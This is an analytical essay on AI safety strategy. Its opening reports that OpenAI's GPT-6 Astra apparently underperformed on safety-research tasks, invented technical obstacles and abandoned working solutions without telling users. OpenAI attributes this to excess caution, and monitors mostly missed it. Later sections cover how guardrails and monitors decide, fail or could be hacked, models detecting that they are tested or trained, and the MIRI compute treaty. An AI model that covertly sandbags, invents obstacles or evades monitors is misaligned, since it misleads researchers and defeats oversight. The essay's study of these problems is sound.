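In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing poor work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff first noticed in August, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model invented technical obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked. One researcher's project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly with another model.

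To test this, OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation in a piece of code, so that the same task looked like either safety research or capabilities research. It then measured how much of the work the model did against a hidden list of requirements. Astra completed about 10% of the requirements when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

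OpenAI then removed different groups of attempts to see what might explain the gap of six percentage points:

| Attempts that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those where the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those where the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

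Doubt therefore accounts statistically for most of the gap, though this doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Much safety research looks sinister out of context. For instance, researchers train models to evade monitors in order to build better monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

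Mowshowitz collected reactions from other researchers in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Neel Nanda argued that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. Soares took the surprise as a sign that developers don't understand what happens inside their models and should back off. Nanda's point seems right even if OpenAI's innocent explanation is true. A researcher who gets an open refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets bad results may conclude that a good safety method is ineffective.

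OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. When it launched Astra, the company had already written that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging, as Transformer reported in September. The gap also counts against Christiano's argument about timing. If the test represented research in general, a laboratory that used Astra for everything would get only about five-eighths as much out of it for safety as for capabilities. One coding test can't establish that, and Sol's result suggests that developers can avoid the problem. But Astra was the newer model, and its gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

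### Bengio's plea and the cost of waiting

Months before this discovery, Bengio had asked AI companies not to use an untrusted AI to design the next generation. He told Wiblin that this was "the most crazy, dangerous bet" and that companies were on track to make it. Current models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model that seems honest may be pretending. A dishonest model could pass its aims on to a successor that would be more capable and better at hiding them. Wiblin expected companies to go ahead anyway and to reassure everyone that the AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing.

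OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, the company also says it doesn't know how to achieve full self-improvement safely. The argument for continuing is that waiting is also risky, because a less careful competitor may achieve it first.

Suppose a developer can let its current AI design a successor now, with a 10% chance that hidden misalignment leads to catastrophe, or wait a year for better ways of checking the AI, which would reduce that chance to 2%. If a careless competitor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during that year, waiting is safer, with a total risk of about 7%. If the competitor's risk is 15%, the total risk of waiting rises to about 17%, and going ahead looks better. Given the 10% and 2% figures, the developer should go ahead if the competitor's risk is above roughly 8%.

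But that calculation assumes that a safe successor would immediately stop the competitor and so remove its risk entirely. If the competitor carries on regardless, its risk is the same either way. With a 15% risk from the competitor, the total is then about 24% if the developer goes ahead and 17% if it waits. The risk from waiting is therefore a good reason to hurry only if the developer can also stop or protect against everyone else. This is the old argument for a pivotal act, and all the same objections apply.

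Developers could also lose less by waiting if they waited together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). That same weekend, OpenAI published its description of how AI was speeding up its research.

Bengio's plea allows useful automation in the meantime. Sonnet 5's winning method for Opus 4.8 consisted of just over 2,000 training examples, which a small team could read in a few days. Training on them is far less risky than letting an AI rewrite the whole training process in code that nobody has time to understand. Bengio would prefer the Scientist AI, but it doesn't yet exist at full scale. Wiblin's summary of the interview includes the objection that it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that there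 is no guarantee, but even a 1% chance of everyone dying makes it irrational not to try.

### Developers who ignore the solution

Even if the research succeeds and somebody publishes a reliable method for aligning superintelligence, developers could ignore it because it costs too much, they don't believe they need it, or they want something else. Someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the safeguards or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", as Bengio put it to Wiblin.

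Even sensible companies might be slow to change. Bengio said the leading ones have enough money to try a different kind of training, but competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the methods they already use. They would be much more likely to adopt a solution that added 1% to the cost of training than one that doubled it.

A solution would still make other measures easier. A government could then require developers to use a safe method, and developers could build powerful aligned AIs to repair software or watch for rogue systems. But governments or developers would still have to take these steps after the researchers had finished, and the alignment method alone would not stop a developer who refused to use it.

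The other three questions have different answers for each part of the research:

| Part of the research | Is knowledge missing? | Can people check the answer? | Who carries it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Yes | Often, by trying them | Researchers |
| Criticising ideas | Yes | Usually, once somebody has pointed out the flaw | Researchers |
| Designing experiments | Yes | In part, since a theory may be missing | Researchers |
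| Running experiments | Rarely | Yes, by repeating them | People or agents |
| Judging results | Yes | Well for known faults, badly for AI beyond human ability | Developers and regulators |

A question-answering system could help with everything except running the experiments, which limits how much it could speed up research. If experiments take up 60% of a project and people keep running them at the old pace, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast even if everything else were instant. That is less than the acceleration METR estimated for Anthropic's models. Researchers could go faster by letting agents run the experiments and using the Scientist AI as a guardrail to check each action, but the guardrail would then need to catch an agent that quietly did the work badly.

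## Monitoring AI systems and AI developers

"Monitoring" can mean checking what a particular AI agent is about to do, as a guardrail supervising a research agent would, or checking whether anyone is building an AI that the law or a treaty forbids. A company can check its own agents with its own staff, but looking for forbidden projects requires access to other people's buildings, which usually takes a government.

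### How the guardrail decides

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how the Scientist AI would check the actions of another AI:

1. It lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would break at least one of these readings.
3. If that probability is above a set limit, it blocks the action.

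Suppose a company tells its agent not to harm customers' data, and the agent proposes moving the data to a cheaper storage firm. The rule might forbid losing the data, letting outsiders see it, or moving it without the customers' permission. Say the guardrail gives the action a 1% chance of breaking the rule on the first reading, 4% on the second and 30% on the third. If these chances are independent, the probability of breaking at least one reading is

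1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.70 = 33%.

With a limit of 5%, the guardrail blocks the move. A guardrail based only on the risk of losing the data would have allowed it.

A guardrail this cautious can block an action that is almost certainly fine. If it lists twenty far-fetched readings and gives each a 1% chance, the total is 18%, so the guardrail blocks the action. Somebody has to decide which readings are plausible and how much risk to accept. When the guardrail blocks an action, the company can ask a person to decide or give the task to a simpler AI with narrower abilities.

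In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues base the test on how much releasing an answer adds to the log-odds of harm:

added risk = ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

If this test were applied to an agent's actions, the agent could keep working in a place like a war zone, where harm is likely whatever it does. But the test measures the proportional change in risk. An action that raises a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% scores 0.69, while one that raises a risk from 10% to 10.1% scores 0.01, although both add 0.1 percentage points. With a limit of 0.1, the guardrail would block only the action in the safer setting.

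The test also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Withholding an answer is usually safe, but if the guardrail blocked every action of an agent running a hospital ventilator, the patient could die. Bengio and colleagues write that an agent needs a cautious default to fall back on, and they leave the analysis of cases where inaction is risky to separate work.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not cap the total risk. One proposed remedy is to set a risk allowance for the whole period and divide it among the actions. If the allowance is 0.1, the agent takes 10,000 actions, and their risks simply add up, each action may add only 0.00001. The guardrail would then need extremely accurate estimates to detect a change of 0.001 percentage points in the probability of a catastrophe.

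Even a perfect guardrail protects people only from the agents it is attached to. Somebody could remove it, and a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary may never install one.

A guardrail may also be too weak for the agent it supervises. Bengio said it should be at least as smart as that agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Somebody would therefore have to train a new guardrail, at similar cost, whenever the leading companies released a much more capable agent, so a small nonprofit can't build one good guardrail and leave it running for ten years.

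### Tests of guardrails so far

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. When LawZero announced its safety argument in July 2026, it proposed experiments to test its assumptions but reported no results. In late November, its research list still included no test of the guardrail.

One experiment on that list bears on monitoring. LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal signals of language models as the models processed a passage, then asked them which sentence was affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, the researchers discuss whether a model could detect that it is being trained. If so, its behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a guardrail that monitors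 it in use would matter more.

Before LawZero was founded, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated slot machine in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The machine had ten arms and exploded if a payout was too large. Before each pull, a guardrail estimated the chance of an explosion and ruled out any arm for which that chance was above a limit. The researchers counted explosions and winnings under several guardrails, including one that averaged over all its theories of the machine and one that was given the true theory. The test allowed only ten possible moves, far fewer than are available to an agent that can write any program.

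Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting ordinary language models as guardrails until a full Scientist AI exists. *OSGuard* (2026) measures how well such models classify a computer-using agent's next action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The most balanced model scored 0.76 out of 1 on unsafe actions. A monitor would get that score if it caught 76% of the unsafe actions and 76% of its alarms were correct.

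Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, judged 60% of all actions correctly. DeAction, a guardrail that other researchers designed for this kind of work, used the same model and did better than it on standard tasks. But DeAction judged only 35% of explicitly unsafe actions correctly, compared with 57% for the model with simple instructions. A company that tested guardrails mainly on routine work could choose the one that is worse at judging unsafe actions.

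Some failures don't involve a harmful action. When OpenAI's Astra model did poor work on safety research, a guardrail that estimates harm would not have flagged any single step as dangerous. To catch this, people would have to compare the finished work with what the model could have done.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Guardrails can't detect AI projects that never install them, so governments would need another way to find forbidden AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, describes one. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would carry out the checks. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles and describes how the two countries might come to adopt them.

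The draft concentrates on hardware because software is much harder to watch. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on ASML's machines. The draft sets limits according to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
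| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data, and inspectors approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden |

Further training of an existing model has a lower cap, 10^23 operations. These limits are strict, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

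Members of the coalition would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. If each chip did 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the largest exempt cluster would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the forbidden level.

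Governments would look for existing chips by tracing sales records, requiring owners to report them, measuring electricity use and listening to whistleblowers. The technical body would monitor chip factories or have them shut down, and no one could sell advanced chips without its approval. Members could also request a challenge inspection, in which neutral inspectors visit a site at short notice. If the inspectors could not determine what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to close.

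A government that received a complaint would have five days to respond. If the coalition confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. They would have to explain publicly why, minimize other damage and stop once the forbidden work stopped.

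The United States and China would decide by unanimous consent, including on challenge inspections. That makes it easier for both to join, but either could apparently veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly offsets this by having each country use its own intelligence operations to check on the other. It also allows members to act on credible evidence without waiting for a unanimous finding.

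MIRI's follow-up describes how governments might accept all this in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits that each could verify, test the methods together and invite other countries to join.

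### Which checks already work

Much of this monitoring needs no new technology. According to 4o4-ai's account of an earlier MIRI paper, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, much as American and Russian inspectors did under nuclear treaties. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder.

| Check | What it would establish | State of the method |
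|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How much hardware a known site has | Usable now |
| Following chip production and sales | Where new chips go | Usable now, if a few companies cooperate |
| Intelligence work, power measurements and whistleblowers | Whether somebody is hiding a site | Usable now, but may miss one |
| Inspectors who stay on site and review code and data | Whether training stays within the limits | Possible now, but intrusive |
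| Remote reports from the chips themselves | The same, with fewer visits | At an early stage |
| Tamper-resistant controls built into chips | That a chip can do only permitted work | Still to be developed |

Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work and that some verification methods may not be feasible. Under the draft, verification would start with inspectors on site because the remote methods aren't ready. Governments could therefore begin without waiting for better chips, but each would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most secret buildings.

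Verification also gets harder every year, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that for developers who are catching up, the computing needed might fall by a factor of up to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, the same hundredfold reduction would take less than 14 months.

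The draft would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. It would ban or control work on methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but not work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. MIRI thinks governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This is the least reliable part of the plan because research is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity.

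The draft also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once someone has, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which MIRI says would take more invasive measures. Given how much research OpenAI's agents already do, this assumption looks much weaker than when MIRI published the draft.

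Holdouts are less of a problem for this plan than for one that depends on everyone's goodwill. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter countries outside it. It estimates that an American halt would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. The argument about the coalition is convincing as long as dangerous AI takes thousands of chips from one supply chain. If a few hundred older chips became enough, a holdout might already own them.

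### Why most alarms would be false

Monitors of both kinds look for something rare, which makes even an accurate detector wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 event in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 99% of dangerous events, and it raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. In a million events, the results would be:

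| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, and 99 of them are real. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%,

or about 1 in 100. This has nothing to do with hacking or deception. Harmless events outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that 1% of them is far more than all the dangerous events together.

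An automatic system that shut down a computer after every alarm would stop about 101 harmless activities for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous event does more than 101 times as much damage as a wrongful shutdown. A guardrail that delays one action by a minute easily meets this condition. A network of pulse emitters like Critch's would destroy hardware, perhaps in a hospital or a power station, and 9,999 such mistakes per million events would be a disaster in itself. People would presumably switch the network off long before it caught a rogue AI.

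A rogue AI could kill everybody, which might justify ruining any number of computers to stop it, but this also assumes that the emitters would still be working when the rogue AI appeared. If dangerous events were a thousand times rarer than in the example, only about 1 alarm in 100,000 would be real.

More accurate detectors would help, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% before half the alarms were real. Another option is to have a second detector check the 10,098 alarms. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. A third such check would leave 97 real alarms and one false one. The extra checks would help much less if all three detectors relied on the same model.

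People could also review the alarms. At ten minutes each, 10,098 alarms would take one person about 210 eight-hour days. Reviewers might stop paying attention after the first few hundred false alarms, and they would be too late to stop an attack that lasted only minutes. A reasonable compromise is to let the machine take mild, reversible actions, such as pausing a program or disconnecting it from the internet, and to leave anything destructive to people.

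The same detector could be very useful to treaty inspectors, even though using it to trigger pulse weapons would be reckless, because a wasted visit does little harm. Suppose it examined electricity and sales records for a million buildings, 100 of which contained hidden AI projects. Inspectors who chose buildings at random would find one project in every 10,000 visits on average. If they visited only the buildings the detector flagged, they would find one in about every 100 visits, making inspections nearly 100 times as productive.

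### Whether somebody could hack the detector

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI could probably be hacked. Computers would have to do most of the monitoring because there would be an enormous amount of activity to watch. Nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI, so the software would be large and complicated, and it would need frequent updates. The reader said that a program that only plays noughts and crosses could perhaps be made impossible to hack, but that software this complicated could not.

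The computer engineer who had criticised the pulse emitters replied that complexity is the wrong thing to look at. What matters is how much of the system an attacker can influence. A monitor is vulnerable because it has to read material that the suspect AI may have written, whereas most secure systems can simply refuse messages from strangers. The engineer suggested limiting the damage through the design:

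- Many separate machines would inspect the traffic, and each could do nothing except send a short alert in a fixed format.
- A central computer with no connection to the outside would collect the alerts.
- Each machine would also signal many times a second that it was still working, so that a crash would be noticed.
- A person would review every alert before anybody acted on it.

An attacker who took over one of the inspecting machines could then cause a false alarm or suppress a real one, but could not easily reach the centre. The engineer added that a detector can make both errors without being attacked. If it makes more errors on its own than an attacker could cause, security is not the main problem, and the system may not be worth building.

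The reader accepted much of this but still worried about updates, and saw four possibilities. An imprecise detector shuts down everything if it reacts quickly and misses the rogue AI if it reacts slowly. A precise detector that nobody updates must have been right from the start about AIs that did not yet exist. If people do update it, each update leaves it exposed, because somebody could attack the developers who write the updates. Neither of them was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour.

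The engineer's design is a good answer to the claim that one break-in would defeat the whole system, but attackers could still tamper with an update, as they did with LiteLLM. The four possibilities are also a bigger problem for a worldwide detector than for a guardrail. A guardrail's owner knows which agent is being monitored, can see every action the agent proposes, and can test an update on last month's actions before installing it. A worldwide detector has to pick out an unknown AI from everything else on the internet.

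MIRI's plan avoids much of this problem because inspectors look for chips, which are physical objects they can recognise without a theory of how a rogue AI behaves.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A system that can find every forbidden AI project could also help a government find its opponents. Yudkowsky had this worry about Critch's immune system, and Bengio has a similar fear about AI in general. He told Wiblin that a small group in control of advanced AI could use it to watch people, shape their opinions and kill those who resisted. He said such a regime would be much harder to remove than the twentieth-century dictatorships.

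MIRI concedes that a government could abuse parts of its proposed agreement, such as the central control of computing and the tracking of researchers. It argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. It also proposes safeguards, including shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. MIRI points out that much of what it proposes has a precedent, since the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research.

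Compared with superintelligence, the agreement is preferable only if it works. If a secret project succeeded anyway, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence. Shared control would help against abuse by one government, but it would protect citizens less if the US and Chinese governments both found the same powers useful.

How intrusive monitoring has to be depends mostly on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. At present, inspectors could focus on large data centres and ignore household computers. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor them all and says it would be morally undesirable to try. Its restrictions on research are therefore partly a way to avoid much wider surveillance, though they require watching some thousands of scientists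 closely. People who object to this would need another way to keep dangerous AI from requiring less and less computing power, or would have to accept that monitoring will stop working after some years.

Guardrails also give power to the people who control them. A guardrail that checks every action of a personal assistant has access to the owner's messages, purchases and medical questions. Whoever writes the safety rule decides what the assistant will refuse to do. A government could define criticism of its leaders as harm, and an honest predictor would then accurately identify and block that criticism. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing which events count as harmful is a difficult moral question, and they don't resolve it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero became a nonprofit partly to protect itself from pressure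 by markets and governments. That may keep such pressure from influencing LawZero's own motives, but it doesn't let LawZero control how a buyer writes the rules.

A guardrail can at least run on the user's own computer and delete the data it has checked, and treaty inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without reading anyone's messages. But these limits make monitoring less effective, because a record of an agent's past actions might reveal a plan that no single action would.

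### What a question-answering system could contribute

The four questions give different results for the different parts of monitoring:

| Task | Is knowledge missing? | Can people check the answer? | Who carries it out? | Does it work against holdouts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's next action | Yes | In part, by testing the guardrail on known cases | The company that runs the agent | No, because they need not install it |
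| Counting chips at a known site | No | Yes, by counting again | Inspectors | No, unless the owner admits them |
| Establishing what the chips are computing | Yes | In part, from code and data | Inspectors | No, for the same reason |
| Finding a hidden site | Yes | Yes, if somebody can get inside | Intelligence agencies | Yes, but finding it does not stop it |
| Stopping a forbidden project | Rarely | There is usually no answer to check | Governments | Yes, if sanctions or force succeed |

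A question-answering system fits the guardrail's job almost perfectly, because the guardrail needs only a probability and a simple rule for acting on it. The system could also rank suspicious sites for inspectors or estimate whether a training run was what its owner said. Mistakes in these two tasks would do little harm, since people would visit a site before anyone punished its owner. But the company or country most likely to build a dangerous AI is also the one most likely to refuse a guardrail and keep inspectors out. In that case, the system could give other governments an early warning and some evidence, but they would still have to decide whether they believed it enough to act.

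## Evidence and forecasts that could help governments agree

Governments respond to a warning only if they believe it, so another candidate task is to use AI to convince them. A developer, or researchers with a question-answering system, would show influential people what AI can do and how likely it is to cause particular harms. Those people would then regulate AI or negotiate a halt.

Critch told supporters of pivotal acts that a developer can use evidence to enlist outsiders. Christiano lists convincing demonstrations of the danger as one way AI could reduce it, but he doubts that they would be enough. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects no strong consensus until AI already poses a serious risk of catastrophe every year. He also thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even with a consensus.

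Yudkowsky considers such plans far too weak. In his example, GPT-4 improves public debate on Twitter, but a careless company could ignore that debate. He is right that informing the public doesn't by itself stop a developer. Critch's plan relies on a much smaller group, the people who can pass laws, sign treaties or close data centres, and it works only if evidence changes what they do.

### What an honest forecaster would supply

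A question-answering system could give officials the probability of a harm, the reasons for that estimate, and a forecast of how a policy would change it. Officials would need to ask about a specific harm, such as "Will an AI-run cyberattack cut off power to a million people before 2029?", rather than "Is AI dangerous?", so that people can eventually score the answer.

Officials would want calibrated probabilities, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If a system gives 200 events a 10% chance each and 60 of them happen, it has understated the risk by a factor of three.

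A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose serious AI incidents occur in 20 weeks out of 100. A system that forecasts 20% every week is perfectly calibrated but never tells anyone which weeks to worry about. A better system forecasts 80% in 20 of the weeks, 16 of which have an incident, and 5% in the other 80, four of which do. It is just as well calibrated and much more informative. Forecasters measure the difference with the Brier score,

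average of (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The first system scores 0.16 and the second 0.07. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance expects the lowest, and therefore best, score by saying so: 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 10% and 0.30 for saying 60%. A system trained on this score therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a danger to get attention. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but training on them can produce somewhat different forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of these rules as training rewards, and a logarithmic score produced the best-calibrated model.

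The reasons behind a forecast matter as much as the number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch whether a new project would help to halve the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system gave a forecast of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's budget was probably too small, few people would bother with regular nasal sprays, and the country doesn't routinely count colds, so a real improvement might be impossible to prove. That last reason has no bearing on whether people will catch fewer colds. An official who read the reasons as well as the number could notice this and ask for a new forecast that sets the measurement problem aside.

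### How AI forecasts compare with people's

In 2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of language models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarises research from that year that tested leading models on 300 questions from a prediction market. The models were consistently overconfident, and mostly did worse than a forecast based only on how often such events happen.

The gap has since almost closed. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' average lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, though people still took the top four individual places. An AI won a separate Metaculus contest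 for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has an interest here because it provides human forecasts to clients, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because its professionals are forecasting now.

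Good Judgment's other objection, which is more serious for governments, is that one older model mostly copied the market prices it had seen. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies markets can't help with questions nobody is betting on, such as whether a foreign laboratory will obey a secret agreement.

AI progress has also been unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If they keep doing so, their forecasts will give governments too little warning.

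### Forecasting what a policy would do

Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, but a government considering a treaty needs to know what will happen if it signs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on questions containing an "if". Experts at the institute expect steady improvement but think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters.

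Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and governments are much more likely to sign a treaty if it is very dangerous.

| | Chance that governments sign | Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| AI is slightly dangerous | 10% | 1% | 2% |

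The treaty halves the risk in both cases. But the probability of catastrophe is 18% given that governments sign and 9% given that they don't, so the treaty appears to double the risk. This is because governments sign mostly in the world where AI is very dangerous. An official should instead ask how likely catastrophe would be if the treaty were imposed or withheld regardless of the danger. That probability is 10.5% with the treaty and 21% without it.

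A system can get closer to this second kind of answer by considering every combination of the relevant circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to work through, but not for an AI. Nobody has shown how well this works, because a government either signs or doesn't, and people never see what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a computer strategy game to study the question, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

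### Informing and persuading

An AI can try to give officials accurate beliefs, whichever policy they then choose, or it can try to persuade them of a conclusion that somebody has picked in advance. Persuasion can be honest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

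AI is now very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in nearly 19,000 text conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including several world champions. It also raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

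The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. An AI trained purely to persuade governments might therefore overwhelm them with doubtful claims.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks of ordinary use. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over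 to the real world.

An official who asks for a briefing has already agreed to listen, so their position is more like the open conversation. But AI's effect may fade before treaty negotiations end. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An AI that only informs people may change their minds as well as one told to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed them. When they removed its instruction to persuade but let it keep presenting facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points on average, not detectably less than with the instruction. Telling it to persuade without evidence worked much less well. Facts may be less decisive in disagreements about future AI, which are partly about things that haven't happened yet.

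Building the system to persuade would also make its warnings much less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If an honest system warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its warning should raise the official's estimate to 47%. A system built to frighten people might warn about 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 10.5%, even if the warning is true. An official who can't tell which kind of system issued a warning has to give it less weight than one from a system known to be honest.

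Trust between countries would be harder still. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American AI trained to make them sign a treaty. But they could test a forecaster on thousands of questions they chose themselves, and both sides could check a public record of its forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already publishes AI and human forecasts side by side, with the AI systems' reasons.

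### Whether evidence is what governments lack

In March 2026, the Trump administration published a plan to leave AI companies largely unregulated. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected firms. Three days later, the US treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that a briefing alarmed Vice President JD Vance, that the White House considered formal oversight of the most advanced models, and that officials asked Anthropic to pause wider access.

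This is almost exactly what Critch predicted. A developer demonstrated a surprising ability, and influential people who had opposed regulation changed their minds within weeks. But the resulting draft order only asked companies to share new models with the government voluntarily for up to 90 days before release, with no penalties. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. According to Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the White House cancelled the ceremony after last-minute objections from Silicon Valley.

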